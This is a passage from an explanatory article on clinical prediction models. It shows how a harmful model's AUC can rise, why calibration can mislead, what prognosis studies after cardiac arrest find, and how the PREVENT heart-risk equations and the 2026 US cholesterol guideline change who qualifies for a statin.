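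The new model is more accurate than the old one throughout. The old model's AUC is 0.50 because it gives everyone the same score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity for a model with only two possible scores. Here sensitivity is the share of survivors in the good-outlook half, and specificity is the share of deaths in the poor-outlook half.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
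|---|---|---|---|
| New model on the old records | 80 / 120 = 66.7% | 460 / 880 = 52.3% | 0.59 |
| New model once doctors use it | 80 / 90 = 88.9% | 490 / 910 = 53.8% | 0.71 |

If a hospital used the new model for a year, survival would fall from 12% to 9%. But if the hospital judged the model by its AUC, it might conclude that the model was working even better than expected. Comparing the models on its old records would show AUC rising from 0.50 to 0.59, and checking again after the year would show 0.71.

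Net benefit does not reveal the problem either. At the 10% threshold, counting survivors as the patients worth treating gives a net benefit of 0.120 − 0.880/9 = 0.022 for the old model and 0.080 − 0.420/9 = 0.033 for the new one. The calculation counts all 80 survivors in the good-outlook half as benefiting from the treatment, although 75 would have survived without it.

The new model also contains all the information in the old one, and it is perfectly calibrated on the old records. But it does not give the chance of survival without treatment. The predictions under intervention that van Geloven and colleagues recommend would have shown 16% against 15% in one half and 8% against 2% in the other, so the hospital could have seen where the treatment mattered.

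### When a harmful model's AUC rises

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the general conditions under which a model can do harm and still appear accurate afterwards. They call a model harmful to a group if the group's average outcome gets worse once doctors use the model, and self-fulfilling if the model's AUC stays the same or rises.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, that doctors previously ignored. Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Now they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, so one group gets the treatment and the other does not. The share of patients in each group stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for exactly one group, so any model that harms a group also makes the average outcome worse.

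With only two groups, AUC depends on the gap between them. Let q be the share of patients in the group with the higher chance of the outcome, d the difference between the two groups' chances, and s the chance in the whole population. Then

**AUC = 0.5 + q(1 − q) · d / (2 · s(1 − s)).**

In the worked example, q is 0.5. When doctors start using the new model, d rises from 0.08 to 0.14 and s falls from 0.12 to 0.09, raising AUC from 0.59 to 0.71. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that AUC always rises when the group whose treatment changed moves further from the other group, and falls when it moves closer.

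Therefore, if a treatment helps both patients with a good outlook and those with a poor one, AUC cannot fall when doctors reserve it for the first group. Either the good-outlook group has gained a helpful treatment or the poor-outlook group has lost one, and both changes widen the gap in outcomes between the groups. This is true whether the model's AUC on the old records was high or low.

When doctors instead treat the patients at highest risk, AUC is certain to rise only if the treatment harms both groups. Few treatments in use do so, because regulators usually require a trial showing benefit on average. AUC could still rise if the treatment harms some patients. The danger that a harmful model will keep looking accurate is therefore greatest where doctors use predictions to withhold treatment from people who seem likely to do badly.

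The same change in AUC can be good or bad news, depending on what doctors did before.

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises, the model was | If AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Helpful |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Helpful | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Helpful | Harmful |
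| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Helpful |

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* (2025), Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at the University of Edinburgh, describes a hospital with a model that predicts recovery after knee replacement. The hospital plans to use the model to find out who would benefit from intensive rehabilitation, but because places are limited, it gives them mainly to patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover more slowly, as the model predicted. Whether using the model has done harm depends on the hospital's earlier policy. If everyone had intensive rehabilitation before, it has done harm. If no one had it, nobody is worse off, and AUC may have risen because the patients with good prospects now do better.

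"Harmful" here refers only to the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose a hospital uses the model to stop giving low-risk patients a drug that lowered their risk from 1.0% to 0.9%. By this definition, using the model has harmed them, even if they are glad to avoid the side effects. The welfare effect also accounts for side effects, so it could be positive.

### How large the rise can be

To find out how much AUC could change, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated results for a range of hypothetical settings. The feature was present in 20% or 50% of patients, and doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. Untreated patients without the feature had a 38% chance of the outcome, which could be good or bad. The feature multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 1.1 and 2.5, and treatment multiplied them by between 0.4 and 2.5. For treated patients with the feature, the odds were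 multiplied by a further factor of between 0.4 and 2.5, so that treatment could work differently in them. Of the 4,840 combinations, the researchers removed those where patients with and without the feature had the same risk in the old records.

For each setting, they compared AUC and the average outcome before and after doctors used the model. The results matched the table above. Even when they kept only treatments that were beneficial on average, AUC rose by more than 0.1 for some harmful models. AUC also rose for some harmful models when treatment worked about equally well in both groups, so the problem does not require the patients with the worst outlook to gain the most from treatment, as they do in the radiotherapy example.

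In one setting in the grid, half the patients have the feature, the outcome is survival, and both the feature and the treatment multiply the odds of survival by 2.5. If doctors treat everyone, 79% of patients with the feature survive, as do 60% of those without it. If doctors stop treating patients without the feature, survival in that group drops to 38%. Overall survival falls from 70% to 58%, while AUC rises from 0.61 to 0.71. These are the strongest effects in the grid, and AUC would rise less with weaker ones. The exercise shows that such results can occur without bizarre assumptions, but not how often they occur in hospitals.

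### When a falling AUC is good news

A model can also appear less accurate because it helps patients. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack, the other 500 have a 10% risk, and no one gets preventive treatment. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.66. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk to 15%. Heart attacks fall from 200 to 125, but AUC falls to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. If the drug had cut the high-risk group's risk to 5%, heart attacks would have fallen to 75, and the model would have ranked patients worse than chance.

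A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it, and heart attacks that the model would have prevented would then occur. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such models "beneficial self-defeating". They suggest that some reports of disappointing accuracy may need to be reinterpreted in light of this effect, including a well-known evaluation of a commercial sepsis model, although poor accuracy in a new hospital can also mean that the model is poor. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that this effect was one of the study's interesting findings, since a drop in performance is normally a reason to stop using a model.

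### Models that stay calibrated

Calibration behaves differently from AUC. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on the old records, so its prediction for each group equals the group's actual rate of the outcome under the old policy. Once doctors use the model, that rate changes by

**(share treated now − share treated before) × the effect of treatment on the outcome.**

The old predictions remain correct only if this product is zero in every group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is not useful for treatment decisions. Such a model either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

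In the worked example, the model predicts 8% survival for the poor-outlook half, but only 2% survive once doctors stop treating them. A calibration plot would show this gap, but AUC would not. The Brier score would improve from 0.104 to 0.079 despite the extra deaths, because survival becomes rarer and easier to predict. In a real hospital, calibration can also drift for many other reasons, such as a change in the patients who come in or a general improvement in care. A gap between predicted and observed survival is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself show that the model caused harm.

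A stably calibrated model can still be useful in some cases. If it leads doctors to stop a treatment that never affected survival, its survival predictions stay correct and patients avoid the side effects. In the radiotherapy example, this would happen if the model led doctors to withdraw treatment only from patients with slow-growing tumours.

Calibration can also hide harm when patients with the same score differ in ways the model ignores. If withdrawing a drug lowers survival by 6 percentage points for half of these patients and raises it by 6 points for the other half, their average survival does not change. The model stays calibrated even though half of them are worse off.

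### How far the results reach

Van Amsterdam and colleagues deliberately kept their setting simple, leaving models with many features, more flexible treatment rules and mixed earlier policies to later work. Mixed earlier policies matter most for reading the table. If the treatment helps everyone, and doctors who previously treated half of each group now treat only patients with a good outlook, those patients gain and the others lose. AUC rises regardless, but whether patients are better off on average depends on which group the treatment helps more. The researchers present the table as a way to find out afterwards whether a model that nobody tested properly did harm, but do not recommend it for monitoring new models.

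None of the six outside experts who commented for the Science Media Centre disputed the findings. Simpson said models of this kind were not yet widely used in the British National Health Service. He also thought the problem was less acute for diagnostic tools, because doctors who use them generally follow existing procedures when deciding on treatment.

Two of the experts were most worried about patients who have had poor care in the past. If a hospital has long undertreated a group, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for that group. Doctors may therefore treat it even less, and the next records will confirm the prediction. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, concluded that doctors must oversee such models. Oversight would help only if doctors ask what treatment could achieve, because doctors who only check whether the predictions are plausible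 would find nothing wrong.

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

The clearest real examples of predictions that may fulfil themselves come from doctors' judgements. Many patients remain in a coma after their hearts are restarted. If doctors expect no meaningful recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that nobody can learn from a wrong prognosis in such a case, because the patient dies after the withdrawal whether or not the prognosis was right.

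Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often this happens. They studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest, of whom 1,431 had died in circumstances that left their chance of recovery unknown. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of the 1,431 because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and the other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Thirty-eight specialists reviewed the cases, usually three or four to a case, and estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

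| Chance of recovery | At least one specialist thought it was this high | All the specialists agreed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 913 patients (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| At least 5% | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| At least 10% | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

A patient counts toward the 64% in the study's summary if even one specialist saw a 1% chance. The typical estimate was below 1%. The specialists were also guessing about something no one can observe, and they knew that the patients had died. The study supports the view that some patients who died might have recovered, but it cannot show how many.

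Some evidence points the other way. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings* reports on a hospital that kept some patients on life support despite a poor prognosis. Its doctors found no unexpected late recoveries during long-term follow-up. But the hospital usually waited at least seven days before withdrawing life support, whereas half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook in the study by Elmer and colleagues came within 76 hours. Results from one hospital with a careful protocol therefore offer limited reassurance about faster decisions elsewhere.

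These deaths cause problems for prediction models trained on them. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the specialists' estimates to study models for 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had unknown chances of recovery. If developers record those patients as failures to recover, a model largely learns when doctors tended to give up. Testing a model only on patients with known outcomes reveals little about its predictions for the rest. Models with similar AUCs on the known outcomes predicted substantially different chances of recovery for the patients whose outcomes were uncertain.

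Shen and colleagues also found that bringing their model closer to the specialists' estimates generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. A hospital that chose the version with the best measured accuracy would therefore tend to get one that disagreed more with the specialists about the patients for whom the decision is hardest. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how good the specialists' estimates are.

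### When high risk does mean high benefit

For many treatments, choosing patients by risk is sensible. Suppose a drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, k. The benefit is then k · r0(x), so the patients at highest risk gain the most. If the side effects are equally bad for everyone and equivalent to h percentage points of risk, treatment is worthwhile when

**k · r0(x) > h, which means r0(x) > h / k.**

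If a drug lowers risk by a quarter and its side effects are as bad as 2 percentage points of risk, doctors should treat everyone whose risk without the drug is above a threshold of 8%. The drug lowers risk by 5 points for a patient at 20% but by only 1 point for a patient at 4%. Statins roughly fit this pattern, and van Amsterdam and colleagues agree that people at high cardiovascular risk can expect to benefit more from cholesterol-lowering drugs than people at low risk. The threshold has to be applied to risk without treatment, though, rather than risk under current care.

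Risk can also be a useful guide when it is less closely related to benefit. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compared three ways of choosing whom to help in five datasets from different fields: by risk, by estimated treatment effect, and at random. The link between risk and benefit varied, but people at higher risk generally seemed to benefit more, so choosing by risk should usually work better than choosing at random. Choosing by estimated effect always did significantly better than choosing by risk when the effects could be estimated accurately, but its results were mixed when unrecorded factors distorted the estimates.

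Treatment effects are much harder to estimate than risks because an effect is the difference between two risks and is usually small compared with either. If a patient's true risk is 12% without a drug and 10% with it, the benefit is 2 points. An error of 1 point in each estimate would barely matter to someone who only wanted to know the risk, but it could make the benefit look like zero or 4 points. Using a good risk model to choose which patients to treat can therefore work better than using a poor model of benefit.

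Even for statins, selecting people by risk and selecting them by expected benefit don't always give the same result. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, a modelling study of Chinese adults, examined people aged 40 to 60 who qualified under only one approach. Those with a risk below 10% but a large expected benefit had an average LDL cholesterol of 4.0 mmol/L. Those with a risk above 10% but a smaller expected benefit averaged 2.4 mmol/L, and more of their risk came from high blood pressure (165 against 145 mmHg). A statin that lowered LDL cholesterol by 40% would reduce it by 1.6 mmol/L in the first group and about 1.0 in the second. The proportional benefit is therefore not quite constant and can be smaller for someone whose risk comes from something other than LDL cholesterol.

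Some researchers argue for a much bigger shift from treating patients based on risk to treating them based on expected benefit. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes an earlier study, *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach* (2023), which analyzed 10,672 participants in trials comparing intensive with standard treatment for high blood pressure. The study used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect varies between patients. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 mmHg would lower cardiovascular risk among those treated by an estimated average of 1.65 percentage points, compared with 9.36 points if only the people predicted to benefit were treated.

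There is reason to doubt that the difference is that large. If people with a pressure above 130 gained only 1.65 points on average, but a large group of them gained more than 9, intensive treatment must have harmed many of the others. According to Inoue, the original analysis of the main trial found no significant difference in effect between demographic groups. The method may have found combinations of characteristics that this simpler analysis missed, but it may also have exaggerated differences that were partly due to chance.

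Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, compared two ways of ranking 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. A team of health workers and pharmacists offered the patients help with medicines, appointments and needs such as food or housing. Some clinics ranked patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, and others switched to ranking them by how much the team's help was likely to lower that risk. Only 20.4% of the patients in the top third overlapped between the two rankings. The risk ranking favoured people with several chronic diseases and many earlier hospital visits, while the benefit ranking favoured people with newer illnesses who had stopped taking their medicines or whose insurer had refused to pay for them.

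Clinics that ranked by benefit had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than the researchers would otherwise have expected, a reduction of about half from 188. The real effect is probably smaller. The team reached only 31% of the patients, and the estimated reduction of 208 among them accounts for about 64 of the 92. The rest of the apparent benefit must have come from patients who never took part. All but one of the researchers worked for the company that ran the programme, and they did not assign clinics at random. The small overlap between the rankings is more convincing than the size of the effect, because it does not depend on the comparison between clinics.

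## The American heart-risk equations of 2013 and 2023

In 2023, an advisory group of the American Heart Association (AHA) published new equations for predicting heart attacks and strokes. The new equations were better calibrated for present-day Americans than the ones doctors had used since 2013, and they predicted a much lower risk for most people. Many people qualified for a statin only because their predicted risk was above a fixed threshold, so millions stood to lose that recommendation without any change in their health. Whether losing it would have harmed them depends on what the new risks mean and where the threshold should be.

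### The two sets of equations

The older model, the pooled cohort equations, estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) began recommending it in 2013. Researchers fitted it to data from about 25,000 people in five research cohorts. They developed the newer model, PREVENT (Predicting Risk of cardiovascular disease EVENTs), from 25 datasets, some of them electronic medical records, covering about 3.3 million people. Average follow-up in those datasets was only 4.8 years, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*.

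Both models use age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, blood-pressure treatment, diabetes and smoking. The pooled cohort equations also use race. PREVENT's developers left race out and added kidney function and statin use. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* lists optional inputs as well, including long-term blood sugar and the deprivation of the person's neighbourhood. PREVENT also covers people in their thirties and can estimate 30-year risk for anyone aged 30 to 59.

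PREVENT's clearest improvement over the pooled cohort equations is in calibration. In *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026) tested both models on 6,098 people who had joined a long-running American heart study between 2000 and 2002. In each of four risk categories, the number of heart attacks and strokes was 50% to 64% of what the pooled cohort equations predicted, compared with 81% to 115% for PREVENT. The two models ranked people about equally well, with C-statistics of 0.730 and 0.727. In *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that PREVENT improved both ranking and calibration, but their result is for fatal events.

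Until 2026, guidelines recommended a statin for adults aged 40 to 75 whose ten-year risk was at least 7.5%. People with diabetes, very high LDL cholesterol or an earlier heart attack or stroke qualified regardless of their predicted risk.

### The projection of 107,000 heart attacks and strokes

*Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) estimated what would happen if doctors switched to PREVENT but kept the old treatment thresholds. It used data on 7,765 adults from a national health survey, weighted to represent the whole country. Among people aged 40 to 79 who had never had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, the average predicted risk fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. About 53% moved to a lower risk category and 0.4% to a higher one.

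The number of adults taking a statin or qualifying for one fell by 14.3 million, from 81.8 million to 67.5 million, and 2.62 million adults would no longer qualify for blood-pressure drugs. The researchers then calculated how many heart attacks and strokes these drugs would have prevented.

| | Statins | Blood-pressure drugs |
|---|---|---|
| People losing a recommendation | 14.3 million | 2.62 million |
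| Share assumed to take the drug if recommended | 40.5% | 66.6% |
| Fewer people taking the drug | 5.78 million | 1.74 million |
| Extra heart attacks and strokes over ten years | 77,000 | 31,600 |

The statin figure is easy to check. The people losing a recommendation had a median PREVENT risk of 5.3%, and the researchers assumed that a statin lowers risk by a quarter, or about 1.3 percentage points for them. For 5.78 million people, that comes to about 77,000 extra heart attacks and strokes over ten years, or one for every 75 people who go without a statin. The total for both drugs is 107,000, slightly less than the sum of the separate figures, because some people would lose both.

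The 40.5% may be too high, because fewer of the 14.3 million might ever have started a statin. Diao and colleagues counted everyone already taking a statin as eligible under both models, so none of the 14.3 million was taking one when surveyed, even though they qualified under the old equations. But the main estimate also leaves out another 5.1 million people who were taking a statin but would not have qualified for one under PREVENT, as well as people who would have received a weaker dose.

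The projection includes one side effect of statins, a slightly higher risk of diabetes. The researchers estimated that lower statin use would prevent 57,800 cases. For every 1,000 people who went without a statin, there would be about 13 more heart attacks and strokes and 10 fewer cases of diabetes. The researchers did not combine these figures into an estimate of overall benefit or harm. They also did not count muscle problems from statins, dizziness from blood-pressure drugs, or the value to some people of not taking a daily pill.

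These omissions matter because more treatment will always look better if only heart attacks and strokes are counted. The best threshold would then be zero, which Diao and colleagues estimate would make 142 million American adults eligible for a statin.

Statin eligibility fell more among Black adults (9.9 percentage points) than among white adults (8.0 points), though the projected share with an extra heart attack or stroke was about the same in both groups. In PREVENT's validation data, observed risk rose by 1.26 points for each predicted point among Black adults, compared with 1.06 among white adults. The corresponding figures for the pooled cohort equations were 0.56 and 0.52, which are larger errors in the opposite direction. PREVENT was therefore better calibrated for Black adults too, but it underestimated their risk, which can leave people without a treatment they need.

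### Risk among people who took no statin

As with QRISK3, many people in PREVENT's data probably started taking statins during follow-up, so its predictions may be closer to risk under current care than to risk without a statin. If so, the predictions could be well calibrated for the population but too low for deciding who should start a statin.

Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, compared the two models in 193,885 members of a Californian health system. The patients were 40 to 75 years old in 2013, with no cardiovascular disease, diabetes or recent statin use. Over the next ten years, 94,558 patients filled at least one statin prescription, and 6,528 patients had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary heart disease. The C-statistics were almost the same, 0.723 for PREVENT and 0.725 for the pooled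 cohort equations. Among people who took no statin, they were 0.777 and 0.778.

The table shows predicted and observed ten-year risks. The last column is a rough calculation from the study's counts, explained below.

| Predicted risk | Average prediction | Observed, everyone | Observed, no statin | Observed, any statin | Estimate if nobody had taken a statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PREVENT** | | | | | |
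| Under 5% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| 10% or more | 12.0% | 11.6% | 17.5% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| **Pooled cohort equations** | | | | | |
| Under 5% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 9.5% |

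(The paper prints 8.2% instead of 9.2% for one group, but its own confidence interval, 8.6% to 9.9%, and its event counts imply about 9.2%.)

For the whole population, PREVENT's predictions were close to the observed risk, while those of the pooled cohort equations were far too high. Among people who took no statin, the pooled cohort equations were more accurate. Their predictions were nearly right up to a predicted risk of 10%, while PREVENT's were too low for everyone above 5%. Lee and colleagues concluded that relying on PREVENT alone to decide who should start a statin could lead to undertreatment.

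That conclusion goes further than the data support. Statins were not assigned at random, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people who started them probably differed from those who did not. Among people with a PREVENT risk of 5% to 7.5%, those who took a statin had a 59% lower risk than those who did not. This is more than twice the 25% reduction that Diao and colleagues took from trials, so most of the difference in risk between the two groups must have another cause.

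One likely cause is immortal time bias. The researchers counted people as statin users if they filled a prescription before a heart attack, a stroke or the end of follow-up, so people who had an early event usually ended up in the no-statin group. This made that group look sicker than it would have if the researchers had sorted people at the start.

The last column avoids much of this problem by combining statin users and non-users. In the same PREVENT group, people who took no statin had 686 events and those who took one had 793. If statins prevented a quarter of the users' events, the users would have had about 1,057 without them. The total would then be 1,743 events among 28,317 people, or 6.2%, almost exactly what PREVENT predicted. The true figure may be lower, because only 11% of the statin users had the drug for most of the follow-up period and the others are unlikely to have had its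 full effect.

By this estimate, PREVENT predicts risk without a statin more accurately than the pooled cohort equations do. The pooled cohort equations would be right about people they placed between 5% and 7.5% only if statins had prevented nearly two-thirds of events. PREVENT seems to underestimate untreated risk by one or two percentage points among people it places above 7.5%, but those people would qualify for a statin anyway. The study is therefore a good reason to report risk with and without treatment, but only weak evidence for returning to the older equations.

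### The 2026 guideline

In March 2026, the ACC, the AHA and other medical societies replaced their cholesterol guideline. The new *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* adopts PREVENT and lowers the thresholds. Khan and Eaton summarise the new rules in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

| Risk category | Old threshold, pooled cohort equations | New threshold, PREVENT | New advice on statins |
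|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5% | Under 3% | Usually lifestyle advice only |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Reasonable after a discussion with the patient |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Recommended |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Recommended at high intensity |

Under a new rule, a statin is also reasonable for adults aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is under 3% if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL. The argument is that damage to the arteries depends on both how high a person's cholesterol is and how long it has been high, so waiting for the ten-year risk to rise may mean treating too late.

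An earlier analysis led by Sadiya Khan, who also led the development of PREVENT, covered adults aged 40 to 75 who were not taking a statin and had no other reason to take one. According to HCPLive's *11 million American Adults Eligible for Statin Therapy for ASCVD* (2025), about 17 million of them had a risk of at least 7.5% under the pooled cohort equations. With PREVENT, 11.8 million had a risk of at least 5%, 17.1 million at least 4%, and 25 million at least 3%. A PREVENT threshold of 4% would therefore have kept the number of eligible people about the same. The guideline has one threshold above 4%, which lowers the number, and one below it, which raises the number.

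### Who gains and who loses a recommendation

Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, calculated the change both ways. A class 1 recommendation means doctors should offer a statin, and a class 2 recommendation means offering one is reasonable. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, made a similar estimate using a smaller set of data from the same national survey. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* summarises a study in which Ahmed Sayed and colleagues made a similar estimate for adults without cardiovascular disease who were not taking cholesterol-lowering drugs.

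| Estimate | Eligible under the old guideline | Eligible under the new guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues, class 1 only | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| Murphy and colleagues, class 1 threshold | 55.2% | 50.4% |
| Diao and colleagues, class 1 and class 2 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| Spitz and colleagues, including the 30-year rule | 39.8% | 54.3% |
| American College of Cardiology, including the 30-year rule | 26% | 41% |

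Most of the disagreement comes from the 30-year rule. Spitz and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the newly eligible people would not qualify without it. According to Diao and colleagues, most adults aged 40 to 59 have a 30-year risk of at least 10%, so the number of eligible people rises by 20.8 million when class 2 recommendations are counted, but falls by 3.0 million when they are not.

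The numbers of people are harder to compare than the percentages. Spitz and colleagues report 11.2 million more eligible adults, but their sample represents 77.8 million people, while Diao and colleagues' represents 180 million adults of the same ages. If the increase of 14.5 percentage points that Spitz and colleagues found applied to 180 million people, it would be about 26 million, close to the nearly 25 million in the study by Sayed and colleagues.

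The net loss of 3.0 million class 1 recommendations combines two opposite changes. Switching to PREVENT at the old threshold removed 10.4 million people, and lowering the threshold to 5% added 7.4 million. Among adults aged 40 to 75, 5.3 million fewer qualify than before, while 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79 now qualify because the new guideline extends the risk rule to them. Diao and colleagues note that trials have found a smaller benefit from statins after the age of 75. The net count doesn't show whether the people who lost a recommendation would have benefited more than those who gained one.

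The change in eligibility also differed by sex and race. Class 1 eligibility fell by 4.0 percentage points among men but rose by 0.6 points among women. It fell by 4.3 points among Black adults and 1.5 points among white adults. With class 2 recommendations included, eligibility rose by 6.2 points among Black adults and 12.5 points among white adults. Diao and colleagues think the racial difference is probably because the old equations used race and estimated a higher risk for Black adults.

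A lower threshold cannot fully correct for this, because it applies equally to everyone, while the new equations reduced predicted risk more for some groups than for others. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, studied 36,430 patients at clinics in Tennessee who were not taking a statin. With PREVENT and a threshold of 7.5%, 78% fewer patients qualified for a statin than under the old equations. With a threshold of 3%, the number who qualified was 27.5% higher than under the old equations overall and 32.7% higher among white patients, but 4.7% lower among Black patients.

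This does not show whether Black patients are worse off. The old equations overestimated their risk, so doctors may have offered some of them statins they had little need for. But Wright and colleagues point out that Black patients who qualify for statins are already less likely than white patients to take them, and that PREVENT may underestimate risk in some groups.

### Would fewer statins have been a mistake?

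Some doctors would not regard a fall in statin use as a problem. In MDedge's *Did Statin Decision-Making Just Get Harder?*, a doctor argues that the risk thresholds for statins are arbitrary and based only on opinion. The American cholesterol guideline uses 7.5%, while the US Preventive Services Task Force uses 10%. The doctor dislikes taking pills and would decline a statin whether his risk was 4% or 8%, but he knows that other patients would take one at either level. The commentary in the American College of Cardiology's *Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Changes With PREVENT Risk Equations* takes the opposite view, that treating fewer people should not be an objective, because the drugs are cheap and the benefits of statins outweigh the risk of diabetes.

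If a statin lowers everyone's risk by a quarter, a treatment threshold of 7.5% implies that the side effects and inconvenience of taking it for ten years are as bad as 1.9 percentage points of risk. A statin would lower the risk of the people in the 2024 projection by only about 1.3 points. If 7.5% is the right threshold, they are better off without the drug, and sparing 5.78 million people the side effects and inconvenience outweighs the extra 77,000 heart attacks and strokes.

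If the right threshold is 4%, the burden of treatment is equivalent to only 1.0 point, and the same people would be worse off without treatment. Switching to PREVENT while keeping the old threshold does harm on average if the right threshold is below about 5.3%, the typical risk in the group, and does good if it is higher. Choosing the right threshold requires the same kind of judgement as setting the weights in net benefit, and better risk prediction cannot replace that judgement.

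Evidence still limits which judgements are reasonable. According to Wright and colleagues, supporters of a lower threshold argue that trials show a net benefit for people with a ten-year risk of 3% to 5%. Diao and colleagues also cite analyses that found statins worthwhile at risks below 7.5%, or below 5%. These findings support the new guideline's lower thresholds, but a patient who strongly dislikes taking medicine could still reasonably refuse a statin at a 6% risk.

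Under the new class 1 threshold, 506 of the 6,098 participants in the study by Murphy and colleagues would lose a statin recommendation, and 25 of them (4.9%) had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Another 215 would gain a recommendation, and 12 of them (5.6%) had an event. If none of these people had been taking a statin, the drug might have prevented about six events in the first group and three in the second. The new rules would mean 291 fewer people with a recommendation and, if everyone followed the recommendations, about three more heart attacks or strokes.

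The new rules could harm a few people much more than most. They moved 242 participants into the low or borderline category even though scans had found substantial calcium in their heart arteries, and 12.0% of this group had a heart attack or stroke. Neither set of equations uses the scan. The new guideline advises doctors to consider a scan when the decision about a statin is uncertain, which should identify some of these patients.

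### Changing a score also changes its threshold

PREVENT and the pooled cohort equations rank people about equally well, but PREVENT's estimates are on average 0.43 times as high. Using PREVENT with a threshold of 7.5% is therefore roughly equivalent to raising the old equations' threshold to 17%. A proposal to raise the threshold that far would have prompted a debate about who should get statins, but switching to better equations could have had a similar effect without that debate. According to a 2023 AHA statement, doctors could use PREVENT within the existing guidelines. Harvard Medical School's *What Will the New Cardiovascular Risk Calculator Mean for Patients?* reports that the researchers who made the projection warned against changing the risk estimates without reconsidering the thresholds.

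Calibration alone cannot show whether a new risk score will help patients, because the effect also depends on the threshold for treatment. The 2026 guideline changed the score and the threshold together, and the policy assumed in the 2024 projection never became the official recommendation. The projection's 107,000 heart attacks and strokes are therefore an estimate of what could have happened under that policy. The estimates for the 2026 guideline also come from surveys and an older cohort, and none is based on a count of events among people whose doctors withheld a statin because of PREVENT.

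## Choosing patients when treatment is scarce

Doctors can offer a statin to everyone above a treatment threshold, and the lung-cancer screening example also assumed enough scans for everyone who qualified. But donor organs and clinicians' time are limited. A clinic with five places can take only five patients, however many others would benefit. If it fills those places from the top of a model's ranking, the ranking only has to put the right five patients at the top, and the order of the rest makes no difference.

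Suppose 10 of 100 patients will have a complication that the clinic could prevent. Model A ranks five of the ten at the top and the other five in positions 51 to 55. Model B ranks five patients who would stay well at the top, followed by all ten with the complication.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Complications prevented with 5 places | 5 | 0 |
| With 10 places | 5 | 5 |
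| With 15 places | 5 | 10 |
| With 55 places | 10 | 10 |

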